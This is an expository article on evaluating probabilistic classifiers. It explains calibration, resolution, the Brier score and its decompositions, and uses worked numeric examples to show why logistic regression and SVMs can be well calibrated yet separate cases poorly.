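# Well-calibrated classifiers with low resolution: how logistic regression and support vector machines can mislead model selection

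## What do calibration, resolution and the Brier score measure?

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loans that default and loans that do not. Many classifiers output a probability for each case instead of a plain yes or no. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the event happens. Resolution is how well they separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not. A well-calibrated classifier with low resolution might predict close to 20% for nearly every case when the event happens in about 20% of them.

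Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, sorted 21 classifiers by their results on 30 datasets. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) fell into the group with good calibration but low resolution, along with a baseline that predicts the same probability for every case. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a case's features into a probability. An SVM separates the two classes by the widest possible margin and needs a further step to turn its scores into probabilities. The combination of good calibration and low resolution matters most to people choosing a model, because the Brier score, a common measure of predicted probabilities, merges the two qualities into one number.

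### Calibration and discrimination

In this example, 200 of 1,000 cases are positive, meaning that the event happens. The share of positive cases, 0.2, is the base rate. Two models score all 1,000 cases, and each outputs only two different probabilities, which keeps the arithmetic short.

- Model A predicts 0.15 for 500 cases, of which 75 turn out positive, and 0.25 for the other 500, of which 125 turn out positive.
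- Model B predicts 0.02 for 500 cases, of which 10 turn out positive, and 0.63 for the other 500, of which 190 turn out positive.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the example of a weather forecaster. For a well-calibrated forecaster, it rains on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.6 and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.3. Model A is perfectly calibrated, since its predictions of 0.15 and 0.25 match the observed frequencies of 75 out of 500 and 125 out of 500. Model B's lower prediction of 0.02 also matches the observed frequency, 10 out of 500, but its upper prediction of 63% is much too high, since 38% of those cases are positive.

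Calibration in the large is a looser requirement, which compares only the average prediction with the base rate. Model A's average prediction is 0.2, the same as the base rate. Model B's is 0.325, so B fails even this requirement. A model can meet it and still be poorly calibrated, because predictions that are too high for half the cases and too low for the rest can have the right average.

Discrimination is the ability to give positive cases higher predictions than negative ones, and on this measure model B now does better than model A. The half of cases that B rates as riskier contains 190 of the 200 positives, while the half that A rates as riskier contains 125.

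The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at each threshold for calling a case positive. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A model with no discrimination therefore has an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1.

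AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher prediction, with each tie counted as half. With 200 positives and 800 negatives, there are 160,000 pairs. Under Model A, the positive case has the higher prediction in 125 × 425 = 53,125 pairs, and 78,750 pairs are tied, so the AUC is 0.578. Under Model B, the positive case has the higher prediction in 93,100 pairs, and 63,800 are tied, so the AUC is 0.781.

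The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a high AUC is no evidence of calibration. If Model B predicted 0.38 or 0.99 for its upper half instead of 0.63, its AUC would still be 0.781. Good calibration is also no evidence of discrimination. On these data, the class-prior model predicts the base rate, 0.2, for all 1,000 cases. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5.

### The Brier score

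Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) explains that under most grading schemes, a forecaster can sometimes get a better score by hedging than by giving the forecast he believes. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge.

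His answer was the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the prediction for case i and yᵢ is its outcome. The score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his version ran from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones. His example of ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

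Statisticians now call a score of this kind a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. It takes two lines to check. Suppose the true probability of the event is q and the forecast is p. With probability q the squared error is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the squared term on the right, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. No other forecast does as well as p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, draws two further consequences from this expression. First, small errors add little to the expected score; a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01. Second, a forecast equal to the true probability can still have an expected score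 above zero. If an event has a true probability of 0.1, a forecast of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.09, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1.

Model A predicts 0.15 for 500 cases, of which 75 are positive and 425 are negative. Each positive has a squared error of 0.85² = 0.7225 and each negative has a squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225, so the average is 0.1275. The average for its other 500 cases is 0.1875, and Model A's Brier score is the mean of the two, 0.1575. Model B averages 0.0196 on its lower half, which is very good, and 0.2981 on its upper half, which is very poor, so its Brier score is 0.15885.

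So Model A has the better score. The class-prior model, which predicts the same probability for every case, scores 0.16. Model B's Brier score is almost the same, even though Model B puts 95% of the positives into one half of the data.

Strict propriety does not rule this out. It guarantees that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities, but it does not determine how two imperfect models should rank against each other. Neither model here gives the true probabilities. Model B's 0.63 is plainly wrong. Model A's 0.15 and 0.25 are right as averages over 500 cases, but they cannot be the true probability of every case, because Model B's predictions pick out a group of 500 cases of which only 2% are positive.

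### Murphy's decomposition

Splitting the two scores into parts shows where they come from. Meteorologists did this early, for forecasts made by people. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that weather services were scoring human experts' subjective rain forecasts long before computers could produce forecasts. Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into two parts in 1963, and in 1973 Allan Murphy arrived at the three-part version that is now in general use.

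The derivation is easiest when the forecasts take only a few distinct values, as they do for Models A and B. All cases with the same prediction form one group. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all cases, pₖ the prediction, and fₖ the observed frequency, meaning the share of the group that is positive. Let b be the base rate.

Within the group, a share fₖ of the cases has squared error (1 − pₖ)² and the rest have squared error pₖ². The average is

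fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖfₖ + fₖ

Adding and subtracting fₖ² turns the right-hand side into a perfect square and a remainder:

(pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

The square is the gap between prediction and frequency. The remainder is the variance of the outcomes inside the group, and it does not contain pₖ at all. Averaging over the groups gives Sanders's result:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

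Murphy's version comes from splitting the last sum once more. The group frequencies average out to the base rate, so Σ wₖfₖ = b. The average of their squares is b² plus their variance around b. Substituting both gives

Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

and therefore

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words, Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, reaches the same result using the law of total variance, by which the variance of the outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups. The variance between groups is the resolution.

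The reliability term measures calibration error, so lower is better. It is zero when every prediction equals the observed frequency in its group, which means that a perfectly reliable forecast has a reliability of zero. Some authors avoid this confusion by calling the term miscalibration. For example, *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) uses MCB for miscalibration and DSC, for discrimination, in place of resolution.

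Resolution measures how far the event frequencies differ between predictions, and higher is better. It is zero if the event is equally common whatever the model predicts. It reaches its maximum, the uncertainty term, if every group consists entirely of positives or entirely of negatives. In the older literature, Sanders used "resolution" for the sum Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ), where lower is better. Yates distinguishes the two meanings by adding the names Sanders and Murphy to the term.

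Like the AUC, resolution describes how well a model separates cases, but it does not depend on whether the model ranks positives above negatives. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, point out that a classifier which predicts 1 for every negative and 0 for every positive has the greatest possible resolution. Its reliability term is 1 and its AUC is 0.

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends on the data and not on the model, so it cancels out when two models are compared on the same cases, but not when they are compared on cases with different base rates. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first looks much better, but only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. The uncertainty terms are therefore 0.09 and 0.2475, which are also the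 scores each diagnostician would get by predicting the base rate for every patient. The first diagnostician did worse than that, and the second did better.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the three terms more practically, by comparing Brier scores. Recalibration replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its group, assumed here to be known exactly. Reliability is the amount by which this lowers the Brier score, and resolution is the amount by which the new score beats the class-prior model's. Uncertainty is the class-prior model's own score. Siegert applied this to 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. The forecasts scored 0.139, the recalibrated forecasts 0.116, and a constant forecast 0.241. Resolution was therefore 0.125, more than half of the uncertainty, and reliability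 was about 0.023.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that resolution is the variance of the predictions after recalibration. The predictions of a low-resolution model would therefore all lie close together once recalibrated.

All this assumes that multiple cases receive the same prediction. Most real classifiers give almost every case a different prediction, so the values of the terms depend on how they are estimated.

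### The problem for model selection

With the formula in hand, the two models look like this. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 throughout.

| Model | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-prior model | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.1575 | 0.578 |
| Model B | 0.03125 | 0.0324 | 0.15885 | 0.781 |
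| Model B after perfect recalibration | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.1276 | 0.781 |

Model B has about thirteen times the resolution of Model A, but its calibration error almost exactly cancels that benefit. The Brier score reflects only the difference between calibration error and resolution, so choosing the model with the lower score means choosing Model A.

That choice is hard to defend if there is any chance to adjust the predictions afterwards. Model B's whole calibration error lies in a single number. Change 0.63 to 0.38 and the Brier score drops from 0.15885 to 0.1276, far below anything Model A can reach. There is no such repair for A. Its two predictions already equal the frequencies in their groups, and no other pair of numbers would score better on the same groups. To improve A, somebody would have to find information that separates the cases, which means new features or a different model. (The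 figure of 0.1276 is a best case. In practice the 0.38 would have to come from other data and would be slightly off. Whether to recalibrate the candidates before comparing them is a question in its own right.)

Suppose a clinic can follow up 500 of the 1,000 patients. If it chooses the 500 ranked highest by the model, it reaches 125 of the 200 who are ill with Model A and 190 with Model B.

The Brier score correctly gives Model A a small advantage if the user must take the probabilities exactly as they come. An insurer who added up Model B's predictions would expect 325 claims and receive 200, while Model A's predictions add up to exactly 200. The score measures the squared distance between the predictions, as they stand, and the outcomes. A better score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learned more about the cases.

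A small change in the predictions can also reverse the ranking. If Model B predicts 0.62 instead of 0.63 for its upper half, its reliability term falls to 0.0288 and its Brier score to 0.1564, which puts it ahead of A. Yet B orders the cases exactly as before, and its predictions for the upper half are still too high, at 62% where 38% is correct.

This second version of B shows that the total can also mislead in the opposite direction. Here the model with the lower Brier score has much worse probabilities, so it would be a poor choice for a user who wanted trustworthy probabilities and could not recalibrate them. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* lists this as a limitation of the score, which may select a miscalibrated model with good discrimination over a better calibrated one with average discrimination. The paper recommends evaluating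 discrimination and calibration separately.

Brier recognized much of this in 1950. Besides his ten forecasts, he tabulated a longer series of 85, sorted into five classes by the predicted chance of rain. The highest class was 0.80–1.00, but the observed frequencies ranged only from 0.07 to 0.50. He concluded that the forecaster had some ability to tell wet periods from dry ones and ought to adjust his scale, which amounts to recalibration. He added that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each class, as well as how closely the forecast and observed probabilities agree. He considered forecasts in the extreme classes generally the most useful, whereas Model A's predictions all lie between 0.15 and 0.25.

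Meteorologists have routinely split the Brier score into its components for decades. Manokhin finds that machine learning practitioners have been slower to do this and routinely compare models on the total score.

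## How can a classifier be well calibrated and still tell cases apart poorly?

The class-prior model is the simplest example, with perfect calibration and zero resolution. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day. This forecaster is well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the frequency.

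Few people would deploy such a model, but a model that does use the features can have a milder form of the same fault because of what calibration requires.

### Calibration and averaging

Suppose the 1,000 cases from the earlier example are patients and the event is a disease. The data include two features, age and scan result, with 250 patients in each combination. The table gives the share of patients in each combination who have the disease.

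| | Normal scan | Abnormal scan | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 60 or over | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| All ages | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Model A uses only age. It predicts a risk of 0.15 for patients under 60 and 0.25 for the others, and it is perfectly calibrated. Yet no combination of age group and scan result has a risk of 0.15 or 0.25. For patients under 60, the risk is zero after a normal scan and 0.30 after an abnormal one. A calibration check cannot detect this difference because it compares the prediction of 0.15 with the share of positives among all 500 patients who received it, which is also 0.15.

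Calibration requires the prediction for each group of cases to equal the group's event frequency, but it does not restrict how the cases are grouped. One could group the patients by age, by the last digit of their phone number or by the toss of a coin, and predicting that frequency for each group would still be calibrated. Bröcker proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every conditional probability of the outcome is a calibrated forecast, whatever it is conditional on.

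Good calibration is therefore easy to achieve if resolution is ignored. Resin gives an example from image classification. Histogram binning, a recalibration method, sorts a model's predictions into a fixed number of intervals and replaces each prediction with the event frequency in its interval. Across seven classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories, one version of this method cut miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003 (both figures multiplied by 100). But discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128 on the same scale, the Brier score more than doubled, and the share of images classified correctly dropped from 78% to 48%. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) point out that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, and conclude that this score is the wrong test of expertise.

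A related mistake is to read a calibrated prediction as the true probability for the individual case. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, collect passages from well-regarded works that do this or come close to it. Their counterexample is a calibrated model that gives everyone in a group a 0.6 chance of cancer. Sixty per cent of the group have cancer, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do.

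### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

The Brier score does penalise this kind of averaging, and a short derivation shows by how much. Let X be a case's features and Y its outcome, 0 or 1. Three probabilities go with each case:

- Q is the true probability of the event given the features. For a patient under 60 with an abnormal scan, Q is 0.30.
- S is the model's prediction. Model A predicts 0.15 for the same patient.
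- C is the event frequency among all cases with the prediction S. Since the model computes S from the features, C is also the average of Q over those cases.

The error S − Y is the sum of three steps, (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y). Squaring it gives three squares and three cross products, and the cross products all average to zero. Among cases with the same features, S, C and Q are constant and Y averages to Q, so any product that contains (Q − Y) averages to zero. Among cases with the same prediction, (S − C) is constant and Q averages to C, which disposes of the product of (S − C) and (C − Q). Only the squares remain. The last of them is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability Q, which is Q(1 − Q). Writing E for the average over all cases,

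Brier = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

*Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) derives this split for every proper scoring rule and names the terms. Calibration loss, E(S − C)², is the reliability term from Murphy's formula. Grouping loss, E(C − Q)², is the loss from giving the same prediction to cases whose true probabilities differ. Irreducible loss, E[Q(1 − Q)], would remain even if the model predicted each case's true probability, Q, exactly.

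For the patients, the terms are:

| Model | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-prior model | 0 | 0.0358 | 0.1242 | 0.16 |
| Model A (age only) | 0 | 0.0333 | 0.1242 | 0.1575 |
| Model B (scan only) | 0.03125 | 0.0034 | 0.1242 | 0.15885 |
| True probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.1242 | 0.1242 |

Model B, which predicts 0.02 after a normal scan and 0.63 after an abnormal one, has a large calibration loss and almost no grouping loss. Model A has the opposite problem. Recalibration removes only calibration loss. In Kull and Flach's example, two models sort eight cases into the same two groups and score 0.5 and 0.47 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. Perfect recalibration would bring both to 0.438, while the true probabilities would score 0.375.

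Coarse groups also have an advantage when training data is limited. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a decision tree with a single leaf, which predicts the class prior for every case. This tree has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.15, and a total loss of 0.5. A more complex tree has a lower grouping loss of 0.12, but its calibration loss is 0.29 and its total loss is 0.75. A leaf's prediction is the event frequency among its training cases, which is less accurate when there are fewer of them. A coarse model can therefore be the better choice on a small dataset, even though it ignores differences between cases.

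### The two causes of low resolution

Resolution does not appear in this three-part split, but it is closely related to grouping loss. Sort the cases by the model's prediction and apply the law of total variance to the true probabilities. The variance between the groups is the variance of C, which is the resolution, and the average variance within them is the grouping loss. Hence

Var(Q) = Var(C) + E(C − Q)²

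or, rearranged, resolution = Var(Q) − grouping loss. For the patients, Var(Q) is 0.0358. Model A has 0.0025 of this as resolution and loses 0.0333 to grouping. For Model B, the figures are 0.0324 and 0.0034.

Low resolution can therefore have two causes. Var(Q) may be small because the features carry little information about the outcome, in which case the remedy is better data. Or the grouping loss may be large because the model fails to use the information in the features, in which case the remedy is a better model.

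Forecasts of US recessions probably show how a lack of information lowers resolution. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the average forecast from a long-running survey of professional economists. On 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006, its resolution was 0.104 for one quarter ahead and 0.018 for four quarters ahead, out of a possible 0.177. Miscalibration was also lower at four quarters, about 0.018 compared with 0.045. The economists presumably had the same skill at both horizons, but they had much less information a year in advance.

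You cannot tell from a single model's results which cause is at work. Suppose a second clinic has the same patients but never recorded the scans. There, the true probability given the features is 0.15 for patients under 60 and 0.25 for the others, so Model A is the best possible model. Its grouping loss is zero and the irreducible loss is 0.1575. In the first clinic, the same model has a grouping loss of 0.0333. The predictions and outcomes are the same in both clinics, so everything computed from them alone is too, including the Brier score, the AUC and the resolution. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux likewise note that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could be optimal if the irreducible loss is close to 0.15, or poor if it is close to 0.

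A stronger model on the same data can settle the matter in one direction. No model can have a resolution above Var(Q), so any model's resolution is a lower limit for Var(Q). In the first clinic, Model B's resolution of 0.0324 implies that Model A's grouping loss is at least 0.0324 − 0.0025 = 0.0299, and nobody needs to know the true probabilities to work this out. (The comparison needs held-out data, because a model that has memorised its training cases can show a high resolution on them without having learned anything.)

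Both models must also have access to the same features. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of solar flares on 577 days. Forecasts from the US agency NOAA and a Korean system, ASSA, were about equally well calibrated, with miscalibration of 0.006 and 0.007, but NOAA's resolution was 0.073 and ASSA's was 0.035. NOAA's result shows that the information needed for higher resolution existed, but ASSA's inputs may not have contained it.

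In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-term study of children and their families to predict outcomes for 1,103 held-out families. The organisers' benchmark models were well calibrated but had very little resolution. For eviction, Dimitriadis and colleagues found several entries that separated the families better than a logistic regression benchmark and would clearly beat it after recalibration, so the benchmark had left information unused. For whether a parent or other main caregiver took part in job training, no team outperformed the benchmarks. This makes it reasonable to suspect that the data contain little more to find, but doesn't prove it.

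Two well-calibrated models can both have low resolution on a dataset whose features determine the outcome completely. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) gives a similar example, in which two well-calibrated experts predict the same event and each only ever gives a probability of 1/4 or 3/4. They both say 1/4 on 1/16 of occasions and both say 3/4 on 9/16, and the event happens on all of these. On the remaining 6/16 they disagree, and it never happens. Each expert's resolution is 0.047, a fifth of the maximum of 0.234, but anyone who hears both can predict the event with certainty.

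### Refinement, sufficiency and sharpness

Statisticians studied how to compare calibrated forecasters long before machine learning researchers did. DeGroot and Fienberg asked when one calibrated forecaster is better than another for every score or decision. Under their criterion, refinement, forecaster 1 is at least as refined as forecaster 2 if someone who sees only forecaster 1's predictions could imitate forecaster 2's by adding random noise. The imitated predictions need not match forecaster 2's on each occasion, but they must have the same statistical properties.

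Model B, once recalibrated to predict 0.02 and 0.38, can imitate Model A if we add noise to its predictions. We change a prediction of 0.02 to 0.15 with probability 23/36 and to 0.25 otherwise, and a prediction of 0.38 to 0.25 with probability 23/36 and to 0.15 otherwise. Of the patients who receive 0.15, 23/36 then come from the group with a 2% risk and 13/36 from the group with a 38% risk, so their overall risk is 15%, as with Model A. Model A can't imitate Model B this way, because noise can only bring the groups' outcome frequencies closer together.

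The class-prior model is the least refined calibrated forecaster, and one that always correctly predicts 0 or 1 is the most refined. Among calibrated forecasters, refinement is equivalent to sufficiency, which David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s to compare experiments. If one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, its expected score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule.

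Many pairs of forecasters, however, cannot be ranked this way. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster gives the exact probability below 1/4 and above 3/4, but says 1/2 for everything in between. Another is exact between 1/4 and 3/4, but says 1/8 for everything below and 7/8 for everything above. Both are perfectly calibrated. Someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 is better off with the second forecaster, while someone who acts above 0.1 is better off with the first. The second has higher resolution, 0.081 against 0.073, but is not the better choice for every user.

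Sufficiency also applies to uncalibrated forecasters, and Bröcker shows that a sufficient forecast has at least as much resolution as the one it is sufficient for. A function of a forecast cannot have higher resolution than the forecast itself, so rounding or recalibrating a model's output cannot add resolution. In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) connects this to grouping loss, which he describes as the gap between the information available and the information that calibration uses. He identifies comonotonicity as a useful criterion, which means, roughly, that the model ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities. Model A fails this criterion because it ranks an older patient with a normal scan, whose risk is 0.04, above a younger one with an abnormal scan, whose risk is 0.30.

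The statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues turned the same idea into a rule that forecasts should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. A forecast is sharp if its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, since a coin toss that outputs 0 or 1 is as sharp as a forecast can be. But if a model is calibrated, the variance of its predictions is its resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that if two forecasts are calibrated and one is sharper, the sharper one is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. They illustrate this with an event that depends on four independent pieces of information. Forecasts that correctly use one, two, three or all four are all perfectly calibrated, with resolutions of 0.032, 0.065, 0.102 and 0.148 out of a possible 0.25.

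### Estimating grouping loss

Grouping loss depends on Q, which nobody observes, but Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux estimate a lower limit for the loss using the same reasoning as the comparison between Models A and B. They use a decision tree to divide cases with similar predictions into regions by their features, then measure the event frequency in each region on cases that the tree has not seen. If the model predicts 0.7 for a group, and the frequencies in two equal halves of it are 0.6 and 0.8, the variance between the halves is 0.01, so the group's grouping loss is at least 0.01. The loss may be higher because this method doesn't detect variation within the regions.

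The raw estimate of grouping loss needs two corrections. Event frequencies would differ between small regions by chance alone, which inflates the estimated variance. Putting slightly different predictions into one bin also inflates it, because the true probabilities in a bin vary partly with the predictions. In a simulation with a known grouping loss, the uncorrected estimate was much too high, and the corrected one was close to the true value as long as the regions were small enough. The method works best with roughly a dozen cases per region.

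The researchers applied it to 15 image classifiers, where the event being predicted was that the model's top answer is correct. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of familiar objects, most models had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. The researchers found little or none on ordinary photographs of the kind the models had trained on. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics that were new to it, but showed no sign of any on the topics it had trained on. A low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one, though, since the tree may have missed the relevant differences.

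*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates to calculate how much grouping loss harms decisions. The harm depends on the threshold for acting. In the cancer example, where a prediction of 0.6 covers people with a true probability of 1 and people with 0.2, a doctor who treats everyone above 0.5 will wrongly treat the second group. A doctor who treats everyone above 0.1 would treat both groups anyway, so the grouping loss does no harm. The harm is greatest when the calibrated prediction equals the threshold. If G is the grouping loss at that prediction, the expected cost is then between G and half the square root of G, in units of the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative.

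They tested this on six pre-trained language models and 14 hate-speech datasets. Their estimate of the harm from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much decisions improved with further training, beyond the gains from recalibration. The Brier score, the AUC and the usual calibration errors each explained a tenth at most. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, a simple method that fits a rising step function to the predictions.

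The paper also proposes a less compute-intensive alternative to further training, recalibrating separately within each region of the features. In the experiments, this improved decisions less than fine-tuning did. For Model A, recalibrating separately for each scan result would replace the predictions of 0.15 and 0.25 with the four risks in the table.

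## Why do logistic regression and support vector machines tend to end up there?

Model A has low resolution because it ignores one of the two features. Logistic regression and SVMs can use every feature and still produce calibrated predictions that separate the cases poorly. The training equations of logistic regression make the average prediction match the base rate, even if the model fits the data badly. An SVM produces scores, and the further step that converts them to probabilities has an equation of the same kind. Both methods therefore get the average right almost automatically, but their resolution depends on how well they suit the data.

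### The balance property of logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum, z, into a probability:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sum z is the log-odds of the event, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The intercept, w₀, is the same for every case, so we can treat it as the weight of an extra feature x₀ that always equals 1.

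Training looks for the weights that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. In logarithms, each case contributes y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the contribution changes with z at the rate

[y/p − (1 − y)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p

Since z changes with the weight wⱼ at the rate xⱼ, the derivative for each weight is the sum of (y − p)xⱼ over the training cases. At the maximum it must be zero:

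Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ = 0 for every feature j

For the intercept, x is always 1, and the equation becomes Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ. The predictions add up to the number of positives, so the average prediction equals the base rate. If a feature is 1 for members of some group, such as smokers, and 0 for everyone else, only that group remains in the sum, so the predictions for the group add up to the number of positives in it.

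Actuaries call the overall match the balance property, which matters to them because an insurer's prices should add up to the claims it has to pay. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn, whose generalised linear models include logistic regression. He stresses that the property comes from the fitting procedure alone and holds whatever process generated the data.

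The property depends on pairing the loss with the right curve, called the canonical link, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the logistic curve. Probit regression uses the cumulative normal curve, which gives each error in the sum its own weight, so the predictions need not add up to the observed total. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) has an example with the cost of workers' compensation claims. A Poisson regression with its canonical link needed no correction, but the predictions had to be multiplied by 1.11 for a gamma regression with a non-canonical link, 1.19 for a set of boosted trees, and 6.64 for a linear regression on the logarithm of the cost.

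Any model's average prediction can be made correct, however little the model has learned. Multiplying every prediction by the same number corrects the total without changing the order of the cases. For a classifier, the equivalent is to shift the intercept until the predicted probabilities sum to the number of positive cases. Wüthrich describes this kind of shift as probably the industry standard in insurance.

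### Why balance is weaker than calibration

Full calibration, which the actuarial literature calls auto-calibration, requires more than a correct overall average. In insurance, it means that each group of customers who pay the same price covers its own claims, as *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) explains. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the intercept's equation gives overall balance but does not ensure local balance.

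Suppose a disease has three equally common stages, and hospitals readmit 10% of stage 1 patients, 10% of stage 2 patients and 70% of stage 3 patients. A logistic regression that treats the stage as a number from 1 to 3 must change the log-odds by the same amount at each step. Solving its two equations gives predictions of 0.04, 0.22 and 0.64. Their average, 0.30, matches the overall readmission rate, but the prediction for stage 2 is more than twice the true rate. If the modeller gives stages 2 and 3 their own 0-or-1 features, the equations force the predictions to be 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. The coding of the features therefore determines which groups have average predictions that match their actual rates.

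Balance also holds only on the cases used for training. In the workers' compensation example, claims averaged 13,001 in the training set and 13,025 in the test set, so a constant prediction that balanced on the training set was slightly too low on the test set. A gap this small hardly matters, but if the event becomes more common after training, the equations do not adjust the predictions.

### A calibrated model that misses an interaction

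In the readmission example, the wrong formula damages calibration, but a wrong formula can also leave calibration intact and destroy resolution. Suppose that transplant donors and recipients each have one of two tissue types, and that a transplant usually works if the types match. Here are the success rates for 1,000 transplants, with 250 for each combination of donor and recipient type.

| | Recipient type 1 | Recipient type 2 | All recipients |
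|---|---|---|---|
| Donor type 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Donor type 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All donors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the donor's type depends on the recipient's. If a logistic regression has one feature for the donor's type and one for the recipient's, its predictions must add up to 500 successes overall, 250 among type 2 donors and 250 among type 2 recipients. Predicting 0.5 for everyone meets all three conditions. The log-likelihood has a single maximum here, so no other weights fit better.

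This model is perfectly calibrated, since half of the transplants with a prediction of 0.5 succeed. Its Brier score is 0.25 and its AUC is 0.5, the same as for the class-prior model. Training has found the best available weights, and more data on the same kind of transplant would not change them.

The modeller then adds a third feature, the product of the other two, which is 1 only if both types are 2. The model now has four equations for four combinations, so its predictions must match the success rate in each one. It predicts 0.9 for matched pairs and 0.1 for the others. The Brier score falls to 0.09, the AUC rises to 0.9, and resolution rises from 0 to 0.16, out of a possible 0.25. The data already contained this information, so the first model's 0.16 shortfall was entirely grouping loss.

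Exact cancellation like this must be rare in practice, and logistic regression can do very well when the effects of the features roughly add up. For the 1,000 patients in the previous section, whose disease risk depends on age and scan result, a logistic regression on both features without a product term predicts risks of 0.013, 0.027, 0.287 and 0.473 for the four combinations. The true risks are 0, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.46. The model's Brier score is 0.1244, compared with 0.1242 for the true probabilities. It has all the resolution that these features allow, and its AUC is 0.82.

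Logistic regression loses resolution when the pattern depends on interactions or curves that the modeller has not included. Methods based on decision trees can find many interactions without help, because each split applies only within the branch above it. The transplant data would be difficult for a simple tree too, since splitting first on either feature improves nothing. For logistic regression, the modeller has to supply the product terms. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, and adding them all creates a different problem.

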